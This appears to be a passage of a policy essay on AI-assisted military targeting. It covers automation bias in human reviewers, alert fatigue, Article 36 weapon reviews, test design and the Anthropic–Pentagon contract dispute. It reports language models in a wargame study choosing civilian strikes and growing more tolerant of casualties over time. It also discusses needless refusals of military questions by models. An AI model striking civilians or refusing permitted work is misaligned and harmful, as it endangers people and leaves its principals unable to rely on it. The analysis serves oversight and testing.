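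Doctors provide the best recent evidence on language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians, who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent did. The researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the physicians. That group averaged 73.3 per cent, and the group with sound advice averaged 84.9 per cent. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points across all six cases. If the gap came entirely from the three altered cases, the physicians lost about 28 points on those.

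Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a wrong AI output. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside ratings that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers got 82.3 per cent of the mammograms right when the rating was correct and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong, while inexperienced readers fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. A legal tool could build the same trust by handling a few hundred undisputed targets correctly, and a reviewer might then accept its bad summary of a disputed rule.

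Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians using conventional resources, yet physicians with access to the model did not score significantly better than those without it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign in doctors' notes that they had simply adopted the chatbot's output. That trial took place in ordinary practice, so it is a useful check on the laboratory results, but it included no planted errors to test whether doctors would catch them.

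Comparable trials with lawyers, military or civilian, are hard to find. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) argues that judges and lawyers are especially prone to trust such systems, and cites a Turkish enforcement office that preferred a model's rent calculation to undisputed documents. One case can't show how common this is, but the office worryingly missed an error it could have found in its own file. In a chapter on responsibility for civilian harm, Devitt says an expert must verify a model's interpretation of military documents and vouch for it. She warns that society may otherwise punish operators for decisions the system nudged them into making.

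### Alerts that people learn to dismiss

Hospital software warns doctors when two drugs may interact badly, and in most systems the doctor can override the warning. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, combined earlier studies and estimated that doctors override 79.8 per cent of these warnings. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) put the figure at 90 per cent, based on 16 articles.

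Many alerts are unnecessary, so a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2 per cent to more than 90 per cent. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the alerts that matter. In targeting, a commander who dismisses a legal flag approves the attack.

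Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined the records of 112 clinicians in and around New York. For every additional reminder per patient visit, the likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder fell by 30 per cent. It also fell as the share of repeat reminders about the same patient rose. The number of patients made no clear difference, and clinicians' response to a new reminder did not decline over time. The study compared clinicians with different workloads and did not change anyone's alerts, so it can't prove that the extra reminders caused the lower acceptance.

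If legal flags worked the same way, reviewers would accept each of four flags on one strike only about a third as often as they would accept a single flag (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). The software should therefore combine all the legal disputes about a strike into one message. It should also stop repeating a question once headquarters has answered it, which is another reason for a single ruling on depots like the one in Case B.

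### Reported review times in Gaza and Iran

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, a system that Israeli forces used in Gaza to identify suspected fighters. The investigation relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, one of whom described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts independently examined whether each target met the legal definitions.

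Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that officers decided on targets in seconds were probably incorrect. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they say that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had accepted. They make this point in a footnote and give no timings of their own, and their account doesn't rule out that some officers spent only seconds on a target. But if they are right, commanders made the most important human decision when they set the confidence level, before any particular name appeared on a screen.

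The public evidence is thinner for the 2026 war with Iran. In *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic’s Fight*, Batt (2026) alleges that American operators approve AI recommendations within seconds, but she names no witness to a review. She is a legal fellow at the Tech Justice Law Project, which has argued in a court brief that such mass approvals are a war crime. Lyngaas quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as telling senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones, but neither he nor the Pentagon officials in the article say how long a review takes. An American strike hit an elementary school in Iran in February, and Iranian state media reported at least 168 children killed. When Lyngaas wrote, the Pentagon was still investigating and it was unclear whether AI had played any part.

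Outsiders can't work out the length of a review from the pace of a campaign either, because it also depends on the number of reviewers. Batt cites a calculation that Israel bombed two targets a minute at the height of its campaign. A single reviewer would have had 30 seconds for each target, but 40 working in parallel would have had 20 minutes. At 1,000 targets a day, the rate an American general gave for his command's system, 14 reviewers on duty around the clock could spend about 20 minutes on each. None of these accounts includes the number of people who reviewed targets.

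Whatever happened in Gaza, 20 seconds per review is a useful figure for testing a procedure. Reviewing the 45 daily flags in the earlier example takes 15 hours at 20 minutes each, but only 15 minutes at 20 seconds each. The sample message about the depot has 84 words, which take about 21 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so a reviewer with 20 seconds would have to decide before finishing it.

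The log would contain 45 approvals either way, so it should also record how long each message was open and which sources the reviewer consulted. A short review does not prove neglect, since an officer who has studied one depot carefully may need only seconds for an identical one. A month of short reviews on different questions would be much stronger evidence of neglect.

### What the countermeasures cost

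The trials above report no measured delay for any of the safeguards below, so the times in this table are assumptions for a workload of 45 flags a day at 20 minutes each.

| Measure | Assumed extra work | Extra time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgment before seeing the machine's view | 2 minutes per flag | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Read both readings, with no recommendation | 1 minute per flag | 45 minutes |
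| Write reasons | 5 minutes per flag | 3 hours 45 minutes |
| Planted test cases | 3 extra flags | 1 hour |
| Second reviewer for one flag in five | 9 repeated reviews | 3 hours |
| Second reviewer for every flag | 45 repeated reviews | 15 hours |

A reviewer who records a judgment first has to look at the facts before seeing a credence or any other sign of the machine's answer. Everyone in the aircraft experiments worked in this order, so those experiments can't show how much it helps. They do suggest a drawback, because people who had already committed to a judgment often refused good advice. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which the most effective designs encouraged users to question an output and verify it independently, which indirectly supports recording a judgment first.

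If the software shows both readings without recommending one, the reviewer has no verdict to copy, though none of the trials described here tested this. Adding an explanation to a recommendation is less promising. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. Even when it shows both readings, the software can favour one by putting it first or explaining it better, so it should vary the order, and lawyers who hold each reading should approve the summary of that reading.

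Written reasons can become another formality. Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2 per cent of 7,098 alerts. The most common reason, given in a third of cases, was "Will Monitor as Recommended". O'Sullivan and colleagues also found that such answers explained little. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that single-site studies have found it feasible to require a justification for overriding severe alerts. Even if the requirement is feasible, it may not improve decisions.

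A reviewer should at least have to write a sentence of his own instead of choosing from a menu. In the bomb-maker's case, he could name a fact that would change his answer, such as evidence that the man had stopped working for the group. He should have to do this whether he approves or refuses. The Pentagon's memorandum on counter-drone equipment requires a signed explanation only for rejecting a request, and the same rule in targeting would make approval the easier choice.

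Planted test cases are flags with deliberate errors that staff mix in with the real ones. The trials with doctors and radiologists, which worked in much the same way, show that planted errors can expose deference, but not that they cure it. A planted flag needs a known answer, so it can test whether a reviewer notices an army truck in a photograph of a supposedly civilian depot, or a summary that misstates the ICRC's guidance. It can't test whether the reviewer chose the right reading, because nobody knows which is right. A reviewer who misses one planted error in five has an 89 per cent chance of missing at least one in ten tests, so the system must cancel any approval of a planted case before it reaches a weapon. Reviewers may also treat a real flag lightly if they suspect that it is a test.

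A second reviewer helps most if he can't see what the first decided. Suppose each wrongly approves 10 per cent of unlawful attacks and an attack needs both approvals. If their mistakes are independent, the pair wrongly approves 1 per cent. If the second reviewer sees the first's approval and follows it half the time, the pair wrongly approves 5.5 per cent. Lawyers who trained on the same manual will share some mistakes, so the real benefit will be even smaller. Requiring two approvals also blocks more lawful attacks. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 20 per cent of them independently, the pair refuses 36 per cent.

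A randomised trial supports one further measure, which is to show reviewers how reliable the model's advice is likely to be. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was wrong in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and coloured traffic light for each case, which the researchers derived from three other language models. Those physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The measure would be difficult to apply to disputed law, because there is no benchmark of correct answers and three models that learned from many of the same texts may agree on the same mistake. A green light would also give the reviewer another verdict to copy without judging the question themselves.

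With every measure in the table except a second reviewer for all flags, the workload rises from 15 hours to 25, and the force needs four lawyers on eight-hour shifts instead of two. The extra work is easier to manage if headquarters settles the common disputes first. In the earlier example, settling those disputes and applying the agreed legal tests left 12 flags. Two lawyers could apply the first three measures to those, handle one planted case and give every flag a second review in about ten hours altogether. None of this is possible in Case C, where the unit has only seconds, so reviewers have to examine the directive for such situations before the patrol leaves.

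### How each rule affects the reviewer

Commanders who can approve departures from the strictest-reading rule may get into the habit of overriding it. Every flag they see concerns an attack that their own manual permits, so they will usually feel justified in dismissing it. After dismissing enough flags about depots and bomb-makers, they may dismiss one about a school just as quickly. The screen should therefore distinguish a block under the state's own reading from a disagreement with another body, and the commander should have no button to override such a block. Removing all overrides from a strict system would prevent the habit, but the force could then not attack any disputed target.

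Credence weighting encourages people to defer to a number. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser had finished extensive testing and 4.6 per cent when it had not. It was sensible to defer more to the adviser that had finished testing. A credence of 0.72 may be only the average opinion of five lawyers, even though it looks like the same kind of information about reliability. Showing it next to a threshold of 0.71 also amounts to recommending an attack. The system should therefore show the commander the range of credences only after he has recorded his first judgment.

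The outcome of escalation depends entirely on the reviewer, because the rule doesn't specify which reading to follow. Suppose the system sends him only attacks that his state's reading permits and another reading forbids. If he approves them all, the force is following the state's reading, with a delay and a signature added, and if he refuses them all, it is following the strictest reading. An approval rate close to 100 per cent should therefore prompt an inquiry. The rate alone doesn't show whether he stopped reading the cases or considered each one and agreed with his manual every time.

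## Reviewing, testing and authorising the chosen rule

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states are parties to the treaty, but according to Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026), fewer than 20 states are known to conduct such reviews. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 is customary law.

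American reviews cover only weapons and weapon systems, whereas Article 36 also covers "means" of warfare. Buchan argues that "means" includes decision-support software that helps to find targets, even if humans make the final decision. On his view, a German force would have to review a program that only proposed attacks on the bomb-maker or the oil depot. An American reviewer might consider the same program outside the scope of review unless it was an integral part of a weapon.

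### Against whose reading the reviewer tests

Article 36 covers every rule of international law "applicable to the High Contracting Party". This phrase identifies the rules that bind the reviewing state, but not whose interpretation of them the reviewer should use. The reviewer works for that state, so he will normally apply its reading. An American reviewer can therefore approve a system that attacks the depot in Case B, while a reviewer who holds the mainstream reading must reject the system or forbid that use.

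A state that buys a weapon can't rely on the seller's legal assessment, or on another state's. This matters more for software that encodes a reading of the law. An ally that buys an American targeting program also gets American legal positions on bomb-makers, depots and tear gas, and its reviewer needs to know whether the ally can change them.

The three rules raise different problems for a reviewer:

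- **Strictest reading.** If the list includes the state reading, the system can't choose an act that the state reading forbids. But the version that pools all prohibitions and then looks for an effective act would fail an American review in Case C, because it shoots where American law would require the less harmful gas.
- **Credence weighting.** The reviewer has to confirm that the program removes every act the state reading forbids before it calculates anything.
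- **Escalation.** The result depends on people, so the reviewer must also examine the default that applies when nobody answers, and whether the time allowed is long enough for a real decision.

A reviewer can also approve a system with conditions. Buchan imagines an armed robotic vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but much less accurately otherwise. The reviewer would give commanders a checklist of those limits. For Case B, the reviewer might require that the system attack no depot of this kind until higher headquarters has ruled on the whole class.

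The reviewer should also record which verdicts would change under the other readings in the register. Article 36 doesn't require this, but some states already consider likely changes in the law, a practice Buchan attributes to cost. A program that is lawful only on a minority reading may need expensive changes if its government abandons that reading.

### When a change calls for a new review

Buchan argues that a material change makes an existing weapon "new". If engineers modify software that defends a state's networks so that it can attack enemy networks, the state must review it again, but making a drone lighter to save fuel requires no new review. He also holds that a state must repeat the review when its international obligations change.

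A new edition of a manual is harder to classify, because the state's interpretation may change while its obligations stay the same. In July 2023 the Pentagon accepted the presumption of civilian status, although no treaty had changed. Software that followed the 2016 manual would immediately have become inconsistent with the state's own reading. The practical answer is to rerun the affected test cases and repeat the review if any legal verdict changes. The table applies that approach to other changes, though only its first row follows directly from Buchan's argument.

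| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| The state joins or leaves a relevant treaty | New review |
| The state's manual adopts a different reading | Rerun affected cases; new review if a verdict changes |
| A court rules against the state | Suspend the disputed use, take legal advice, then treat as a changed reading |
| A court rules against another state, or the ICRC publishes a new view | Update the register; rerun cases if that body is on the system's list |
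| The supplier or the force updates the model | Rerun every case; new review if a verdict or a flag changes |
| Someone changes a credence, a loss value or the default | Treat as a change to the rule, with the same approval as the original |

A model update requires testing the system on the whole set of cases, because nobody can tell beforehand which answers the update will affect. For example, an update meant to help the system recognise trucks could change how it describes a depot, and therefore whether it finds the entry on war-sustaining objects.

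### A test plan

Lawyers should build the case bank from the register of disagreements, writing several versions of each dispute. In one version of Case B, civilian traders buy all the oil, and the correct result is a legal disagreement. In another, military trucks refuel at the depot, and every reading permits the attack, subject to proportionality and precautions. In a third, nobody knows who refuels there, and the correct result is a question for intelligence staff. The lawyers must write down the expected results before anyone runs the system.

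Testers can then count three kinds of error.

| Error | Share of which cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed disagreement | Those in which the readings differ | The system treats the civilian-only depot as undisputed |
| Needless refusal | Those in which every reading permits the act | It refuses to attack the depot where military trucks refuel |
| Needless flag | Those in which the readings agree | It sends that same depot to a lawyer |

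They have to report all three, because a system that flags everything never misses a disagreement. In the earlier example, 255 of the 300 targets proposed each day were undisputed. If the system flags 5 per cent of those, reviewers spend more than four extra hours a day on about 13 unnecessary cases.

The testers also need to know how far the lawyers agree. Two lawyers should separately apply the same named reading to each case. Suppose they agree on 85 cases out of 100. If each permits about half the attacks, they would agree on about 50 cases by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is then about 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If each permits about 90 of the 100 attacks, they would agree on about 82 by chance, and kappa is only about 0.17. The testers should leave cases on which the lawyers still differ after discussion out of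 the error counts, since those cases have no agreed answer.

For escalation, testers should record the share of flags that reviewers answer before the deadline as well as the average response time. With a 15-minute deadline, reviewers could average 12 minutes and still answer one flag in five late.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the system is tested on 300 disputed cases and misses none. If its true miss rate is m and the cases are independent, the probability of that result is (1 − m)^300. This falls to 5 per cent when

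m = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

so the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true miss rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. They can't say that it is zero. With 45 disputed targets a day, a miss rate of 1 per cent would let through about 14 unnoticed disputes a month.

| Disputed cases tested | Misses | Upper limit on the true miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 6.4% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
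| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Only disputed cases count towards this limit. If a bank of 300 cases has the same mix as the daily targets, only 45 of them are disputed, and the true miss rate could still be as high as 6.4 per cent even if the test finds no misses.

Rewording inflates the number in a similar way. A team could reach 300 by writing ten versions of each of 30 disputes. If the system treats all ten versions alike, the team has tested only 30 cases, and the upper limit is 9.5 per cent. Testers should also run each case repeatedly if the system is a language model, because it can answer the same question differently each time. A model that misses a given dispute one time in ten will pass a single run of that case 90 per cent of the time.

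The limit also applies only to cases like those in the bank. If an enemy changes how he stores fuel, the system will face a different mix of cases. Cases drawn from the register also cannot expose a dispute that is missing from it, so lawyers from other countries should write some of the cases without seeing the register. The developers should never see the final set, because once they have corrected the system against particular cases, its results on those cases are a poor guide to how it will handle new ones.

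### What tests of language models have found

The Oxford study *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* is the most detailed published test of language models on targeting. Toby Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, using GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 for 30 each. In each crisis, one model played six unnamed countries over 14 turns and chose three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. Fifteen of the listed actions were strikes, five each on military, dual-use and civilian targets.

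| | Gemini-2.5 | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one civilian strike | 16.7% | about a third | 66.7% |
| Civilian strikes per run (95% interval) | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 14.77 | 16.83 | 17.43 |

Each run contained about 252 choices, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target only about 1.4 per cent of the time. But the options included a hospital and a refugee camp, and a single strike on either is serious. The number of runs is also small. Gemini's 16.7 per cent is 5 runs out of 30, which is compatible with a true rate of about 7 to 34 per cent. After correction for multiple comparisons, Gemini and LLaMA were the only pair of models whose numbers of civilian strikes differed significantly. The region made little difference.

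The models grew more tolerant of harm as the crises went on, which is the most useful finding for a tester. Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian strike a casualty score based on past attacks. The average score rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Single questions would not reveal such a change, so some test cases should be long sequences in which the disputed target appears late.

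Drinkall acknowledges that a list with so many strikes may have encouraged aggression, that the casualty scores are rough, and that no human officers played the same scenarios for comparison. The study also provides little evidence about legal disagreement. Every reading of the law protects a working hospital, so a model that bombs one fails to follow settled law. The dual-use strikes, on targets such as power plants and ports, come closer to disputed questions, but Drinkall counts them without deciding which were lawful.

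The benchmark *WARBENCH* (2026) places leading commercial models under extreme simulated stress to look for their blind spots in international law. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 models for accuracy and refusals, using 519 prompts based on the American law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics regulations. It found that the models varied substantially in how well they followed this doctrine.

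The prompts in *ARMOR 2025* come from American doctrine, so they test the state reading. A model could answer all 519 correctly and still give the wrong answer when asked whether the ICRC would protect the bomb-maker. Testers could extend the benchmark by asking the model how each listed body would answer every prompt and scoring whether it identifies where those answers differ.

### The record of each decision

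A record should let a later reviewer reconstruct what information the system had, which law it applied and what the human did. An invented entry for Case B might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Facts | Civilian traders buy all the oil; no military vehicle refuelled in 14 days of observation |
| Versions | Recognition model 4.2; register of 1 March; edition of each legal source |
| Readings | American: permits. Mainstream: forbids |
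| Rule and result | Strictest reading; attack blocked and sent to higher headquarters |
| Review | Named officer; message open for 14 minutes; both sources opened |
| Decision | Refused at 2324: "Income too small to justify the legal risk" |
| Afterwards | Military truck refuelled two days later; case reopened |

The versions matter because Blycha and colleagues want software to judge each act by the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment. An investigator who consulted the manual in force three years later might apply a reading that the commander never had. The Pentagon already has a similar requirement for its software developers. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, under guidance in force since 8 September 2026, developers who use AI to write software must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used.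 The guidance does not cover targeting decisions.

The force should also record refusals, because without those records nobody can count the attacks forgone, as in Afghanistan. It should store all the records where the component that proposes targets can't alter them, and rerun a sample each month with the stored versions. If a rerun gives a different verdict, the force should investigate, because either the record is incomplete or the model's answers vary.

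Outsiders will probably see little of the review, testing and authorisation, because states usually keep their weapon reviews secret, though France has proposed that they exchange information about their procedures. A government could publish a system's error rates and the number of overrides without revealing any target.

### Who may change the rule in the United States

Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on autonomous weapons and requires senior officials to approve many of them before development and again before fielding. It is a Pentagon document, so a president can have it rewritten without an act of Congress. President Trump ordered an update in June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The update was due by 3 September, but no published version is known. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or kept the new text private, as it did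 with its revised targeting doctrine in April.

In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) points to the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and argues for updating the definitions. That update could change which systems need senior approval.

According to a summary on Mondaq, the memorandum requires national security AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and to operate under law and policy. Contracts must ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a system. The memorandum orders standard AI testing methods within 120 days and requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act inconsistently with these policies.

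These terms allow any of the three rules, provided the government chooses it. The Pentagon could order a system that applies the strictest reading and keep control of the list of readings. A supplier that added the ICRC's reading on its own initiative, and gave the government no way to remove it, would probably breach the required clause.

The ban on modification also helps testers, because a result from 300 cases applies only to the version they tested. But it also prevents a supplier who finds a dangerous fault from correcting it immediately. The contract should require the supplier to report the fault and offer a fix, which the force can test before installing.

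### The Anthropic dispute

The memorandum followed a dispute over who may limit the military use of an AI model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeal court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Anthropic refused such a term on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

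Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. In August a federal district court in California held the designation unlawful under one procurement statute. On 25 September the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld it under another, by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the California court required a bad motive and found none. The appeal judges did not dispute that finding, but the majority held that the statute before them did not require a bad motive, while the dissenting judge thought it did.

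On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeal court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably grant it, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

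The government's strongest argument is that the state is accountable for its use of force and must be able to rely on its equipment. Its evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic's claim that a possible operation would breach the company's terms. The department feared that people could die if a model refused during an operation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

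Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. A supplier can add that it knows its model's weaknesses better than the customer does, and that a customer who dislikes the terms can buy from someone else. The department could answer that the law of war already forbids a weapon that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, so "lawful" use already requires some reliability, though the department alone would then judge how much is enough.

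Anthropic's two limits are not readings of the law of war. No general treaty bans autonomous weapons, so the company was refusing uses that may be lawful. Both courts ruled on procurement law, and neither ruling, as reported, defines "lawful use".

### What "lawful" means when the readings differ

If a Pentagon contract doesn't define "lawful", the department will presumably apply its own manual. Under that manual, attacking the depot in Case B and using tear gas in Case C are both lawful. A German ministry that signed the same contract would consider the tear gas illegal, so the supplier would have promised one customer support for a use that another considers illegal.

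The clearest definition of "lawful" names the customer's manual and its edition. A definition based on the treaties that bind the customer would leave disputes unresolved, since Germany and the United States are both parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention and still disagree about tear gas. A definition based on what a court would decide would leave most cases open, because few strikes reach a court. The customer could still widen the contract by rewriting the manual, so the supplier should receive notice of any change and have the right to stop supplying new versions of the system after a fixed period. The force would keep the version it had already tested, and the supplier could not switch it off.

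A supplier can also influence how the law is applied without writing a contract term, by training a model to decline certain military questions. Those refusals act like an extra legal reading that nobody entered in the register. If the model declined to assess the depot, the staff wouldn't know whether it was following the mainstream reading, applying company policy or misunderstanding the question. If both sides measure needless refusals before they sign, the government learns where the model will fail, and the supplier can show which limits it disclosed.

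### Australia's published policy

As a party to Additional Protocol I, Australia has a treaty duty to review new weapons. Its Department of Defence published a guide to these reviews in April 2024. As Buchan quotes it, the guide extends the review of autonomous weapon systems (AWS) "across the AWS lifecycle", from the first idea through purchase to service in the field. A reviewer can find a weapon generally lawful subject to stated "employment considerations".

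Buchan thinks that Article 36 requires a new review only after a material change, not continuous review. This is easier for a small legal staff to follow, but Australia's approach suits software better, because a series of small updates can add up to a different system even if none seems material alone. Rerunning the case bank after every update would give Australia most of the protection of continuous review, and its lawyers would have to examine only the verdicts that changed.

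The Australian guide keeps legal reviewers involved while a weapon is in service, whereas NSPM-11, the American memorandum, concentrates on stopping a supplier from interfering with the weapon. An Australian force that bought an American system would need both kinds of control. It would have to review the system under Australian law and be able to replace the American reading without the supplier's permission.
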